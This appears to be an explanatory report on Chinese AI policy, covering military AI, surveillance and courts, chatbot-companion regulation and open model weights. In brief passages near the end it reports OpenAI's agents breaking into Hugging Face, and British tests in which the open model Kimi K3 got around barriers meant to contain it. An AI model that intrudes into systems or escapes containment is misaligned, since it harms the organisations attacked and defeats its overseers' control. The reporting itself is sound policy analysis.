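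The timing of the chip limits supports the view that Washington wants to hold China back, but it is weak evidence of whether Washington uses safety appeals to do so. Trump's government tightened the limits while rejecting the slowdown that Amodei wanted. The guardrails are slight evidence against the view that safety appeals are meant to contain China, because a government that raised safety only for that purpose would have little reason to accept limits on itself. The strength of this evidence depends on what the two sides put in the guardrails.

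### What would settle the question

Several things that either government or the companies might do would be informative:

| Issue | Would weaken the containment reading | Would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| American companies' pace | A company holds back a finished model for safety reasons while a Chinese rival catches up | Releases continue at full speed while the same companies lobby for controls on China |
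| Chip controls | Washington offers to relax some of them in return for limits it can verify | Washington tightens them whatever China does about safety |
| Inspection | Evaluators apply the same tests to American and Chinese models and publish the results | The rules bind only foreign or open models |
| Research | American laboratories share methods for detecting deception or escape | They treat all safety research as a commercial or state secret |

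Sharing research would probably be the easiest first step. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, suggested in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the two governments share AI research and find a way to define urgent safety concerns. Inspection is harder, because Leicht and Singer describe the science of verification as still at a very early stage. Without verification, a Chinese official cannot know whether an American company has slowed down, and the company cannot prove that it has.

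China's own conduct would show whether the containment argument is sincere or an excuse. Beijing could offer to let outside evaluators into its leading laboratories in return for access to chips and equal limits on American companies. If Washington refused, Chinese critics would have their best evidence so far that American safety appeals are meant to hold China back. If Washington offered the same deal and Beijing refused, fear of containment would no longer explain the refusal, and it would be more likely that Beijing wanted to develop AI without limits.

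## Military AI as an advantage and as a danger

Suspicion of the United States gives China a reason to want AI weapons, but Chinese officers and defence scholars have disagreed for years about how much to expect from them. In 2017 Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi warned that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" He headed the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) argued that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) saw AI as a "trump card" that could revolutionize warfare.

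Ding drew on Kania's work a few months later but found no consensus within the PLA. Most of the Chinese academic writing he knew of discussed projects at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and much of it was speculative. He thought the PLA's first uses of AI might be fairly limited, such as protecting China's nuclear deterrent. Liu's job was to promote new military technology, so his enthusiasm is weak evidence of what other generals thought.

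### What supporters expect

Chinese doctrine describes military modernization as three overlapping stages. *Mechanization* gives a military tanks, ships and aircraft, *informatization* connects them through networks, and *intelligentization* uses AI to interpret data and help make decisions. The third stage should make *intelligentized warfare* possible. Xi told the PLA in 2017 to speed up intelligentization, but as of 2024 the military had published no official guidance on how it would fight such a war.

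The PLA cares so much about data because of its main theory of victory, "system destruction warfare", under which it would try to paralyse an enemy by hitting the points on which everything else depends. If ten missile launchers rely on one radar, for example, an attacker need only destroy the radar. AI could help find that radar among thousands of other objects.

Supporters expect gains in several areas:

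- **Drones.** Swarms would strike targets together, and fewer soldiers would have to enter the battlefield.
- **Targeting.** Software would combine satellite images, radar and sonar to find and track ships, aircraft and vehicles.
- **Logistics.** AI would predict equipment failures so that crews could replace parts in time.
- **Command.** Decision-support systems would sort incoming reports and suggest options, so that officers could act before the enemy did.

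Liu called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to "overtake on the curve", a racing metaphor for passing a rival on a bend. China might never match the United States in submarines, for instance, but better sensors and software could make American submarines easier to find.

### The case for caution

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, 59 of which discuss obstacles to developing or using it. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. People with other or unknown affiliations wrote the remaining 11. More than three-quarters appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies, whose editors evidently find such doubts acceptable.

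Few of these writers oppose military AI. They generally want China to develop it because they see it as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war. Bresnick also treated recommendations as signs of weakness in the PLA, because openly criticizing it can damage a career. That is sensible, but it may exaggerate the writers' doubts, since an engineer who calls for better sensors might just want money to build them.

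Many of the writers think the models are unreliable. Neural networks trained on too little data can fail in unfamiliar conditions, and an enemy can fool them with *adversarial samples*, inputs designed to cause mistakes. A pattern painted on a warship's deck might make an image-recognition system classify the ship as a ferry. Some also said that AI could not reason for itself or tell soldiers from civilians. The claim about reasoning is hard to defend now that language models do original mathematics. The worry about civilians remains, because a commander may not learn who was in a building until after a strike, whereas a mathematician can check a proof before relying on it.

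Military data for training AI is scarce in China. The country has not fought a war for more than four decades, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data exists only on paper. Even data from a real battle might not help much, because people have to label it before a model can learn from it, and they may never find out what a blurred radar signal was.

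Weak testing makes this worse. The writers considered China's military standards and evaluation methods inadequate. If the PLA trains a targeting model on data from its exercises and tests it on more data from the same exercises, the model could score very well and still fail in a war.

Officers may also misjudge how far to trust the system. A commander who can't see why it recommends a strike may ignore it and lose the advantage of speed. The writers also warn of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Both could happen in the same headquarters. Officers might dismiss the system on a quiet day and defer to it when reports arrive faster than they can read them.

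Most of the scholars Bresnick cites think that AI could encourage pre-emptive strikes and arms races and make escalation harder to control. According to the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2021), Chinese scholars have called the point at which combat becomes too fast for human control a battlefield "singularity". For example, a Chinese ship's defence system might mistake a drone's turn for an attack and fire, and an American system might fire back two seconds later. Both systems may have followed their rules, but the two governments would learn of the exchange only after it was over. This danger requires only fairly simple machines, unlike the runaway superintelligence that some Chinese scientists fear.

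The dangers are greater with nuclear weapons. Some writers fear cyberattacks on the weapons and their command systems. A government that can't tell whether an enemy is inside its networks might be tempted to launch while it still can. Other writers object to using AI in nuclear early warning because nobody could explain why the system had raised an alarm.

### Speed and central command

The main attraction of military AI is faster decisions, but the Party insists on central command. Mao's rule that the Party commands the gun still applies, and officers cannot freely delegate important decisions to subordinates, let alone to software. Bresnick suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that this centralization may prevent the PLA from using AI decision support well.

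Suppose a drone finds a missile launcher that will move in two minutes, but permission to fire takes five. Software that identifies the launcher in one second instead of thirty won't help. To strike in time, the PLA would have to let a local officer decide, let the drone fire under conditions set in advance, or get an answer from headquarters much faster.

AI could strengthen central command by letting a few trusted commanders direct many more units. This option fits the Party's habits best, and some of the PLA's requests to suppliers suggest interest in it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes a request for a system that could control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. It also reports that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps.

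This works only while commanders can communicate with those units, and Chinese writers doubt that the PLA's networks would survive intense fighting. If an enemy jams the link, the 80 craft must return to base, wait, or choose targets themselves. Returning would preserve central control, but it would let the enemy defeat the whole group with a jammer. The more intense the fighting the PLA expects, the more reason it has to let machines act on their own, even though the Party is reluctant to give officers that freedom.

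### What the PLA has asked for

*Civil-military fusion* is the policy of using civilian companies and universities to strengthen the armed forces, and military research to help the economy. Ding thought the degree of integration would be critical to whether AI revolutionized Chinese warfare. The PLA needs outside help because China's state-owned arms conglomerates have struggled to develop the necessary technology.

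Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. These are public invitations for suppliers to bid, and some are surprisingly specific:

| Purpose | Example of what the PLA wanted |
|---|---|
| Strategic warning | Software that predicts the course of events from news and other public data |
| Land targeting | Recognition of camouflaged people |
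| Undersea warfare | Identification of underwater targets from sonar data |
| Space | Algorithms that determine a satellite's orbit |
| Influence operations | A searchable library for making deepfakes, with source material in at least ten languages |
| Defence against deception | Four models for detecting deepfakes |

Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The PLA seems to be trying out many ideas cheaply. It also showed particular interest in countering American strengths at sea and in space, which fits Liu's hope of overtaking.

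The collection leaves out classified projects, and a request does not prove that anyone delivered a working product. The documents are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues withheld references to individual documents because they are sensitive, so other researchers cannot easily check them.

CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, an earlier study, found 343 AI-related equipment contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. That count isn't directly comparable with the 9,000 requests, because it covers contracts from one year, while the requests span two years and include related goods such as virtual reality and smart manufacturing. The PLA's interest in AI has probably grown, but the growth can't be measured from these figures.

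### Whether civil-military fusion has worked

The 2021 Five-Year Plan set the PLA the goal of speeding up the combined development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, and Xi has endorsed this goal repeatedly. Such doctrine is evidence of what leaders want, and it gives the PLA strong political reasons to seek civilian technology. However, even years of support from Xi do not guarantee that a policy will produce working technology.

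Procurement is better evidence on military-civil fusion, and it is moderately favourable. The PLA aimed many of its requests at commercial firms that had not worked with it before, and earlier CSET research found that its AI suppliers had become more diverse. Fusion therefore appears to have widened the pool of suppliers. It has also made the military share the civilian industry's dependence on foreign technology. Probasco and colleagues found signs that the PLA wanted advanced American-designed chips and was using Chinese language models trained on American processors. This supports the security case for the chip controls that Chinese commentators call containment.

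Exercises can show whether soldiers know how to use what companies supply. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during a joint exercise with Cambodia. It looked much like the models Chinese firms sell to civilians, so at least some commercial hardware is reaching troops. But walking beside an operator in a planned demonstration is an easy test. A drill in which one side jammed the other's communications and fed false data to its sensors would reveal far more, especially if the PLA published the failures.

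The most dangerous uses of military AI have the least evidence of deployment. China has reportedly used generative AI in influence campaigns aimed at Taiwan, where mistakes do little harm because a clumsy fake video may just not spread. For targeting and command, the public evidence is mostly about what the PLA wants to buy. Larger follow-up orders for systems that began as three-month experiments would be a good sign that military-civil fusion was producing equipment commanders trust.

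### Human control of weapons

China has supported limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, but it has defined such weapons narrowly. In 2018 it backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its position paper that year listed five characteristics of these weapons: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of circumstances or target, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would not cover a drone that chooses and attacks its own targets, as long as someone could stop it.

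More recent statements express concerns similar to those of the cautious military writers. In September 2026 Sun Lei, China's deputy representative to the UN, urged governments to approach military AI carefully to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. His appeal did not commit China to giving up any particular weapon.

Beijing was slow to promise that humans would keep control of nuclear launches. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use* (2024) explains that the United States, Britain and France had already made this pledge in 2022. China would have gained little from negotiating over a commitment Washington had already made, and might have seemed to be following at American urging. Even so, when Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024, the two leaders affirmed that humans should control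 the decision to use nuclear weapons.

That understanding covers the decision but not necessarily the information a leader bases it on. If an AI warning system reports fifty incoming missiles and a leader has ten minutes to respond, a human still decides, but relies on the system's report. Stokes (2025), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, proposed that Trump and Xi extend the understanding to other nuclear powers and have their governments work out how to implement and verify it.

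### What each side said after Shenzhen

The American account of the November 2026 meeting goes well beyond nuclear weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Xinhua's Chinese account of the meeting did not mention military decisions. It said Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI's *anquan* risks and keep AI always under human control. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since official summaries leave things out and "always under human control" is broad enough to cover weapons. But China publicly confirmed the nuclear understanding in 2024, so the 2026 omission is more noticeable. A Chinese officer objecting to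 an autonomous weapon could not cite Xinhua's text as a clear instruction.

The two governments use different terms for AI. Bessent spoke of "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. In Xinhua's account, Trump refers to super intelligence and Xi to artificial intelligence. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said in September that it respected the American choice, but Xi evidently hasn't adopted the term. The difference is harmless while both terms mean AI in general. If Washington later reserved "super intelligence" for the most powerful systems, the American version of the promise might not cover ordinary targeting software.

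In unofficial talks that began in 2019, experts from the two countries also found that the lack of shared definitions made it hard to understand each other's positions. They published a joint glossary in August 2024, as Brookings (2025) recounted.

Bessent's wording also needs clarifying. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. An officer who approves every strike is "involved", but arguably so is one who releases eighty drones with orders to attack anything that looks like a radar. "Major" is just as vague, since a single defensive shot might not count as a major operation even though it could start one. CNAS (2022) noted that some shipboard defence systems did not require human judgement, although nuclear command in both countries still did.

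Limits on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than traditional arms control limits. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a drone that needs human approval to fire may differ from one that doesn't only in a software setting, which its owner can change after the inspectors leave.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear systems may be easier to reach than other agreements on AI or nuclear weapons. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026 without a successor, and China is still expanding its arsenal. A promise to keep humans in charge of launches, however, would not require any country to give up missiles. Agreements on conventional weapons are more difficult because autonomy could determine who wins.

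Xi and Trump also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for US-China relations. If the Chinese text of that plan includes the military promise and defines a "major" operation, the PLA will have a rule to follow in training, and other governments will be able to hold the PLA to it.

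## AI in policing, courts, public services and online speech

There is much stronger evidence that the party-state uses AI to manage Chinese society than that its army can fight with it. The official case for this use goes back to the 2017 AI plan, which said AI would give early warning of trouble in infrastructure and public safety, and track changes in what groups of people think and feel. The plan therefore called AI "irreplaceable" for keeping society stable.

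Supporters also promise shorter queues, safer streets and courts that treat similar cases alike, all of which most people would want. Hangzhou's "City Brain", a platform that Alibaba helped to build, uses traffic cameras to adjust the lights, which can clear the road for an ambulance. In September 2026 Hong Kong announced plans for its own City Brain. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) lists the plan among its concerns about surveillance. The benefits and the concerns can both be real, because the same system can also follow a protester's car.

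### How software checks a criminal case

In 2018 Ding noted that Shanghai was testing an AI system that reviewed evidence in criminal cases. Known as the 206 system, it works roughly as follows:

1. Police upload witness statements, photographs and forensic reports, and the software turns them into searchable text.
2. The software compares the file with a checklist of the evidence that the alleged offence requires.
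3. It flags gaps and contradictions, such as an unsigned statement or two witnesses who put the suspect in different places.
4. The police correct or explain the problems, and prosecutors and judges then work from the same file.

Officials introduced the system partly to prevent wrongful convictions. It could well catch a careless investigation, but software can confirm that a suspect signed a confession much more easily than it can detect whether the police forced him to sign.

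Other court software finds similar past cases, suggests sentences and drafts documents. In 2022 Xu Jianfeng, head of the Supreme People's Court's information centre, said the courts' digital systems had cut the average judge's workload by more than a third. His centre was responsible for those systems, and the figure measures speed, not whether rulings were just. A better evaluation would give the same files to judges with and without the software and compare their mistakes.

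Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, warned that year in a Chinese law journal that judges could become dependent on such systems and that the companies behind them could gain influence over justice. Part of the danger comes from how courts set up the software. If judges must explain in writing why they rejected a suggestion but can accept one without comment, accepting is the easier choice for a busy judge.

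In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court barred AI from replacing judges, however advanced it becomes, and made judges responsible for every decision. It is not known whether Zhang's article influenced the court. The article did not visibly harm her career, since she now heads an institute of AI law and has written an officially approved commentary on the labelling of AI content.

### Surveillance and Lao Dongyan

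Facial recognition spread through Chinese cities with little public debate. Sixth Tone's *How the Cameras Reached China's Front Doors* (2020) describes a Shanghai seafood salesman who no longer needed a key because a scanner on his building's door recognized his face. Ding reported that the Ministry of Public Security was building what was said to be the world's largest facial recognition database, and that officials praised *predictive policing*, the use of data to guess who will commit crimes or where crimes will happen.

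In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used in Xinjiang, the north-western region where the state has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The platform behind the app combined records from checkpoints, cameras and phones, and flagged people for officers to investigate, for reasons such as using an unusual amount of electricity. Such a system can seem accurate even if it is not, because when police detain the people it flags, the detentions look like proof that it was right.

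In October 2019, Lao Dongyan, the Tsinghua law professor who later lost her social media account over the national digital identity scheme, opposed facial recognition at security checks in the Beijing subway. In an essay quoted in China Digital Times' *Lao Dongyan*, she argued that data held by a company in China is in effect held by the government. She wrote that the people who control the data "have their own selfish desires and weaknesses", so nobody can know how they will use it, and that hackers may also steal it.

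The next year, Lao led homeowners in opposing compulsory face scans at the gate of their housing compound, and the local authorities dropped the requirement after talks with her. Many people shared her complaint. Global Times' *Facial recognition systems boycotted at some Chinese cities’ residential communities* (2020) quoted Beijing residents who felt the scanners invaded their privacy, so even a state-backed tabloid treated the objection as reasonable.

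Officials were far less tolerant when Lao criticised the state's own surveillance during the pandemic. In January 2022 she wrote that everything was being done "in the name of security or social stability", and the post disappeared within 20 minutes, according to CCAS, an Indian research centre. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese censors delete post hitting out at mass, high-tech pandemic surveillance* reports that censors removed another post that May. Two days later she asked the country's highest judicial bodies to pay attention to the privacy risks of big-data monitoring. In September her account, which had more than 400,000 followers, was suddenly empty. Stella Chen of the South China Morning Post could not establish how or why, and Lao would not comment.

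Events that summer had supported her main fear. Bank customers were travelling to the city of Zhengzhou to protest over frozen savings when their phone health codes, meant for tracking COVID-19, turned red and barred them from public transport. Patricia Thornton, who studies Chinese politics, puts the number affected at 1,317. The city disciplined five officials for this, but just a few officials with access to the system had already kept people away from the protest.

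### The wildlife park case and privacy law

In 2019 Guo Bing, a law lecturer in Hangzhou, bought an annual pass to a wildlife park that admitted visitors by fingerprint. The park then switched to facial recognition and told him he could not enter without registering his face, so he sued. A court awarded him 1,038 yuan in 2020 and ordered the park to delete his facial data, and in 2021 an appeal court ordered it to delete his fingerprints too. Neither court granted his wider request to strike down the park's rules on biometric entry.

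Guo's case attracted national attention, and a few months after the appeal the Supreme People's Court told judges to support residents who refuse a face scan and want another way into their own buildings. Since June 2025, businesses generally may not make facial recognition the only option where another method would work. Guo suffered no known reprisal, but he was suing a zoo, not the police. The court's guidance covers civil disputes, so it is little help to someone on a police watch list.

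China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, has the same imbalance. It does apply to government bodies, which may collect only what their legal duties require. But they have more exceptions than companies and face weaker penalties:

| | Companies | Government bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Usually needed, unless another legal ground applies | Not needed for legal duties |
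| Telling people about the collection | Required, with narrow exceptions | May skip it if telling them would get in the way of those duties |
| Serious violations | Fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover | Orders to correct the problem, and discipline for the staff responsible |

Some difference between the rules for police and those for companies makes sense, since police can't ask for a suspect's consent before searching for him. But in many countries a judge must approve the more intrusive kinds of surveillance, while Chinese police generally approve their own. Strict rules for companies don't make up for this, as Lao argued in 2019, because investigators can require a company to hand over data it collected lawfully.

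### The national online ID

The dispute over the national online ID involves a trade-off between privacy from companies and privacy from the state. Chinese websites have long had to verify their users' identities, so many private firms hold people's names and ID numbers. In March 2024 a police official, Jia Xiaoliang, proposed that the state do the checking instead, and the Ministry of Public Security and the CAC published a draft that July. According to The East is Read's *Beijing's online ID initiative ignites debate*, people could apply for a digital token linked to their national identity card, and a shopping site would then receive an encrypted string of characters instead of a name.

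Biometric Update's *China censors online criticism of digital ID plan* summarizes the official argument that the digital ID would stop companies from collecting too much data. An academic writing for a public security bureau said that trials had cut the data collected from users by 89%, according to The Paypers' *China launches cyber ID system despite privacy concerns*. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't measure what the state can learn. A central system may record every service a customer logs in to, even if a shop no longer sees her name.

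Lao compared the scheme to fitting a surveillance device to each person's online activity. Her account was suspended for three months as a result, according to IBTimes UK's *'Surveillance on Steroids'*. The human rights organizations CHRD and ARTICLE 19 warn in *China's Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025) that the measure would restrict free expression and hinder the work of rights defenders. Other law professors objected, but the final rules stayed close to the draft, according to KVIA, an American television station.

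The service opened in July 2025. Officials say it is voluntary, but critics fear it will become compulsory. The main sign of this would be that people who decline it find it harder to open accounts than those who accept. Lao was still a professor at Tsinghua in late 2025 and was posting again, at least about criminal law.

### Algorithms that manage couriers

Delivery couriers complained that, under the platforms' algorithms, their own hard work made the job harder. A platform estimates how long a trip should take partly from earlier trips. If couriers run red lights to finish in 25 minutes instead of 30, their faster times shorten the next deadline, without any manager having to decide that anyone should break the law.

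Besides the CAC's rule protecting couriers' pay and rest, seven agencies told platforms in July 2021 not to use the "strictest algorithm" to judge workers. For instance, if recent trips on a route took between 22 and 40 minutes, the platform should set a deadline somewhere in the middle rather than near 22. Enforcement seems to have been slow. Meituan, one of the two platforms in the original exposé, did not promise to end its fines for late deliveries until 2025.

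The journalists and sociologists who described the problem helped to change the rules, and some of the sociologists became regular commentators on it. Chen Guojiang, a courier, made much the same complaint, but he could bring couriers together through the large chat groups he ran, which gave them advice and support. Beijing police detained him in February 2021 and held him for nearly a year.

### What became of social credit

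Many foreigners believe that the Chinese government uses AI to give every citizen a score. This was a reasonable fear in 2018, when Ding described plans for constant monitoring, though he noted that the system was still at an early stage. What China built is quite different:

| Expected in 2018 | What exists |
|---|---|
| One score for each citizen | No national score; many separate records and blacklists, mostly about businesses |
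| AI that watches behaviour all the time | Largely ordinary files on court rulings, taxes and licences, which agencies share |
| A score that affects mortgages, jobs and schools | Specific penalties for people on specific lists |
| Private companies supplying the technology and data | Commercial scores, such as Alibaba's Sesame Credit, that stayed separate from the government's lists |

The common picture of social credit merges several real schemes. Some towns gave residents points. Rongcheng, on the east coast, started everyone at 1,000, added points for conduct such as volunteering and deducted them for conduct such as breaking traffic rules. Sesame Credit produced a score, mainly for use in Alibaba's own services. The courts keep a national blacklist of people who can pay a judgment but refuse to, and bar them from buying plane or high-speed rail tickets. Since 2020 the State Council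 has told officials to impose such penalties only where a law or regulation provides for them.

The blacklists can still do serious harm, especially to someone listed by mistake, but they need little AI. The Xinjiang police platform does more of the automated monitoring that people feared in 2018 than social credit does.

### "Core socialist values" as a test

Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to uphold "core socialist values". The twelve official values include prosperity, democracy, freedom, patriotism and friendship. Engineers can't test a model for these directly. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) explains that the CAC's standards committee, TC260, solved this some months later with a document on how to check training data and answers.

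To pass under the 2024 document, a model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics or history at all. It also means the model must give approved answers to some sensitive questions. Yaqiu Wang notes that tests of the main Chinese models have found systematic limits on what they say about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi. She argues that this control deletes facts and also determines what users regard as settled or controversial.

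Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, with a notice people can see and a hidden marker in the file. Guo and Zhang compared official texts and found that terms for generated content and labelling were the most influential in the Chinese ones. Labels help a pensioner recognize a fake video of her grandson asking for money. The hidden marker identifies the service that made a file, which helps investigators trace satirical videos as well as fraud.

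### Chatbots that form emotional bonds

The newest rules address people's emotional dependence on chatbots. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (Yang, 2026) describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who talks to her smart speaker every day, thanks it for the weather forecast and asks an AI assistant on her phone whether she can eat sweet potatoes with diabetes. Many families would welcome such help, but officials worry about what happens when AI starts to replace the family.

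Their best-known figures come from a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, cited in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Over 60% had used AI, and more than 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people. The survey doesn't show that AI caused the loneliness, since a child with no friends may turn to a chatbot because it is always there. American lawsuits also influenced the debate. Singer and Sheehan found that Chinese policy discussions often cited the case of a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a character on the Character.ai app.

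The CAC published a draft in December 2025, which set off what Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* calls a heated discussion among Chinese AI specialists. The final rules, as summarized in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), differ in several ways:

| Issue | Draft | Final rules, in force since 15 July 2026 |
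|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Human-like AI that interacts emotionally, which could have meant nearly every chatbot | Only *ongoing* emotional interaction; customer service, education and work assistants are exempt |
| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent from each user | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| A user who talks of suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The company steps in and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
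| Minors | Companion services allowed with a guardian's permission | Virtual partners and relatives banned |

The change on training data helped the companies most, since almost all of them train their models on users' conversations. The scholar Jeremy Daum had objected to having a human take over a conversation, because a stranger suddenly appearing in a chat the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. Only the rule on minors became clearly stricter. Adults may still have virtual partners, but companies must not design services to replace real relationships or make users dependent. If a user shows signs of dependence, the service must issue a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.

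The fines are small, at no more than 200,000 yuan, but the CAC can also order a service to close. Several companies acted before seeing how strictly it would enforce the rules. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba ended the companion features in their main chatbots, Doubao and Qianwen, on the day the rules took effect. Tencent had removed its own two weeks earlier. Many users moved to other chatbots, some of which began to ask for identity documents. Companies now need to identify all their users to protect children from these services, and monitor users' emotions to detect dependence.

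### Three reasons for restraint

People who want limits on AI in Chinese society have at least three reasons. *Paternalists* want to protect people from choices that harm them. Zhang Linghan told Chinese media that emotional chatbots could weaken users' ability to resolve conflicts and form deep relationships. Wang Meihua, writing in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily* in July 2026, compared taking conclusions from AI to eating bread that someone else has chewed, which feeds a person but doesn't make them strong.

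*Legal-rights* arguments are about what people are entitled to decide, know and challenge. Lao and Guo, for example, wanted to be able to refuse face scans. *Stability* arguments are about threats to public order and Party rule, and they underlie the ban on AI content that incites subversion or separatism.

Paternalists, defenders of legal rights and officials worried about stability can all support the same regulation, which makes their views easy to confuse. Suppose a lonely woman of 40 spends every evening with a chatbot boyfriend that sometimes produces jokes about the government. The paternalist would have the app tell her to take a break. The defender of legal rights would let her carry on, and would stop the company and the police from reading the conversation. The official would care mainly about the jokes. The new rules require companies to address the paternalist's and the official's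 concerns, but address the rights defender's only in part, by limiting what companies may do with her data.

The most ambitious official argument for restraint is *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans"), an essay published in *Qiushi* under the pen name Wen Ping on 15 July 2026, the day the chatbot rules took effect. Wen asks whether people will give up their own judgement and submit to algorithms as predictions improve. Drawing on Marx, Wen argues that a machine extends human powers and must not come to dominate the people who made it. The essay also uses the old Chinese distinction between the Way (道) and the tool (器), in which the tool is useful only while the Way governs it.

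Much of this is paternalist, including the call to teach the public to see through algorithmic recommendations. But Wen comes close to a legal-rights argument in warning that ordinary people become mere "data nodes" when AI controls who gets information, resources and opportunities and they can neither understand nor question how it works. The proposed remedies are new laws, ethics reviews throughout a product's life, and traceable, explainable systems for which someone can be held accountable.

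Lou (2026), in *The Twilight of Cognitive Sovereignty*, predicts that leaving thinking to AI will weaken the mind as disuse weakens a muscle. Lou imagines "mental gyms" where people practise thinking unaided, but fears that only an elite would use them, dividing society into those who master AI and those who depend on it. Chen and Li, in *Deconstructing the “Empowerment” Myth*, argue that technology in schools lets companies turn education into a product and also strengthens the government's control over it.

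Wen assigns duties to companies, platforms and developers but doesn't mention the police or the courts. Wen's warning about data nodes still closely fits the case of the Zhengzhou depositors. They could not understand or question the health code that kept them out of the city, and the officials who turned it red answered to their superiors.

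## Two undecided policies, on open model weights and a national AI law

Beijing has not yet decided whether Chinese companies may keep publishing the weights of their best models, or what to put in a national AI law. Each decision would affect safety, security, growth and social control. Officials can praise both growth and safety in a speech without choosing between them, but the decision on weights is harder to hedge because a company must either publish a model or withhold it.

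### Why Chinese companies give models away

On 3 November 2026, staff from three companies defended open models at the World Internet Conference in the eastern town of Wuzhen. Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, said the reason for opening models was to make general AI arrive sooner. According to Guangming Daily's website, Gao said a company might keep its lead for a while by blocking its competitors, but this could slow progress for everyone. Feng Wen of MiniMax said developers now share experimental data and accounts of their mistakes as well as weights, so that others needn't repeat failed work.

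Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, emphasized cost and privacy. A hospital, for example, could run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone or needing an internet connection. Alibaba has released more than 460 downloadable models.

The commercial case for open weights depends on customers abroad. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society found that people and firms in China pay little for chatbots and other text services, so Chinese laboratories' growth now comes mainly from foreign demand. Open weights help win these customers because nobody can switch off a copy that a customer already has. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both for everyone (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking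 at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). The government later lifted the controls on Fable, but a foreign company that had built its products on the model would have had good reason to look for a Chinese alternative.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that the popularity of Chinese open models is a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. That dependence would be weaker than dependence on a subscription service, since users can keep the model they have even if they fall out with Beijing. They would still need China for the next version, and perhaps for chips that run it well.

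Supporters also say that open models help security teams defend computer networks, because the teams can inspect and modify the models. The best example comes from the United States, where OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, because more restricted American models had proved less useful, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

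### What a company cannot take back

Liu also made one of the clearest arguments against release. Once a model is public, it spreads so widely that its developer can't easily fix a problem, and it has no safeguards outside the model itself. A company that runs its own chatbot can block a dangerous request, ban the user and correct the fault overnight. It can do none of this if a criminal has downloaded the model. The only safeguards left are those trained into the model, which the criminal can try to remove with further training. Gao accepted that openness could make the harm from AI worse, and said that DeepSeek was studying ways to limit some of its models' abilities.

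Neither concluded that companies should stop publishing model weights. Liu argued that holding back models would not solve the problem and that many more people needed to work on it. But British tests have shown that Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, can get around barriers meant to contain it. If a model like that misbehaves on someone else's computer, its developer may never find out.

Gao's main argument for releasing model weights is that openness brings general AI closer, but people who fear losing control of general AI could see that as a reason against release.

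Other objections concern revenue, foreign competition and censorship more than accidents. Schaefer points out that larger models cost more to train, which tempts developers to sell access instead of giving the weights away. Publishing them also gives foreign rivals the results of Chinese research. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to answer the political questions that regulators require public chatbots in China to refuse.

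### Moonshot's filter and Alibaba's closed model

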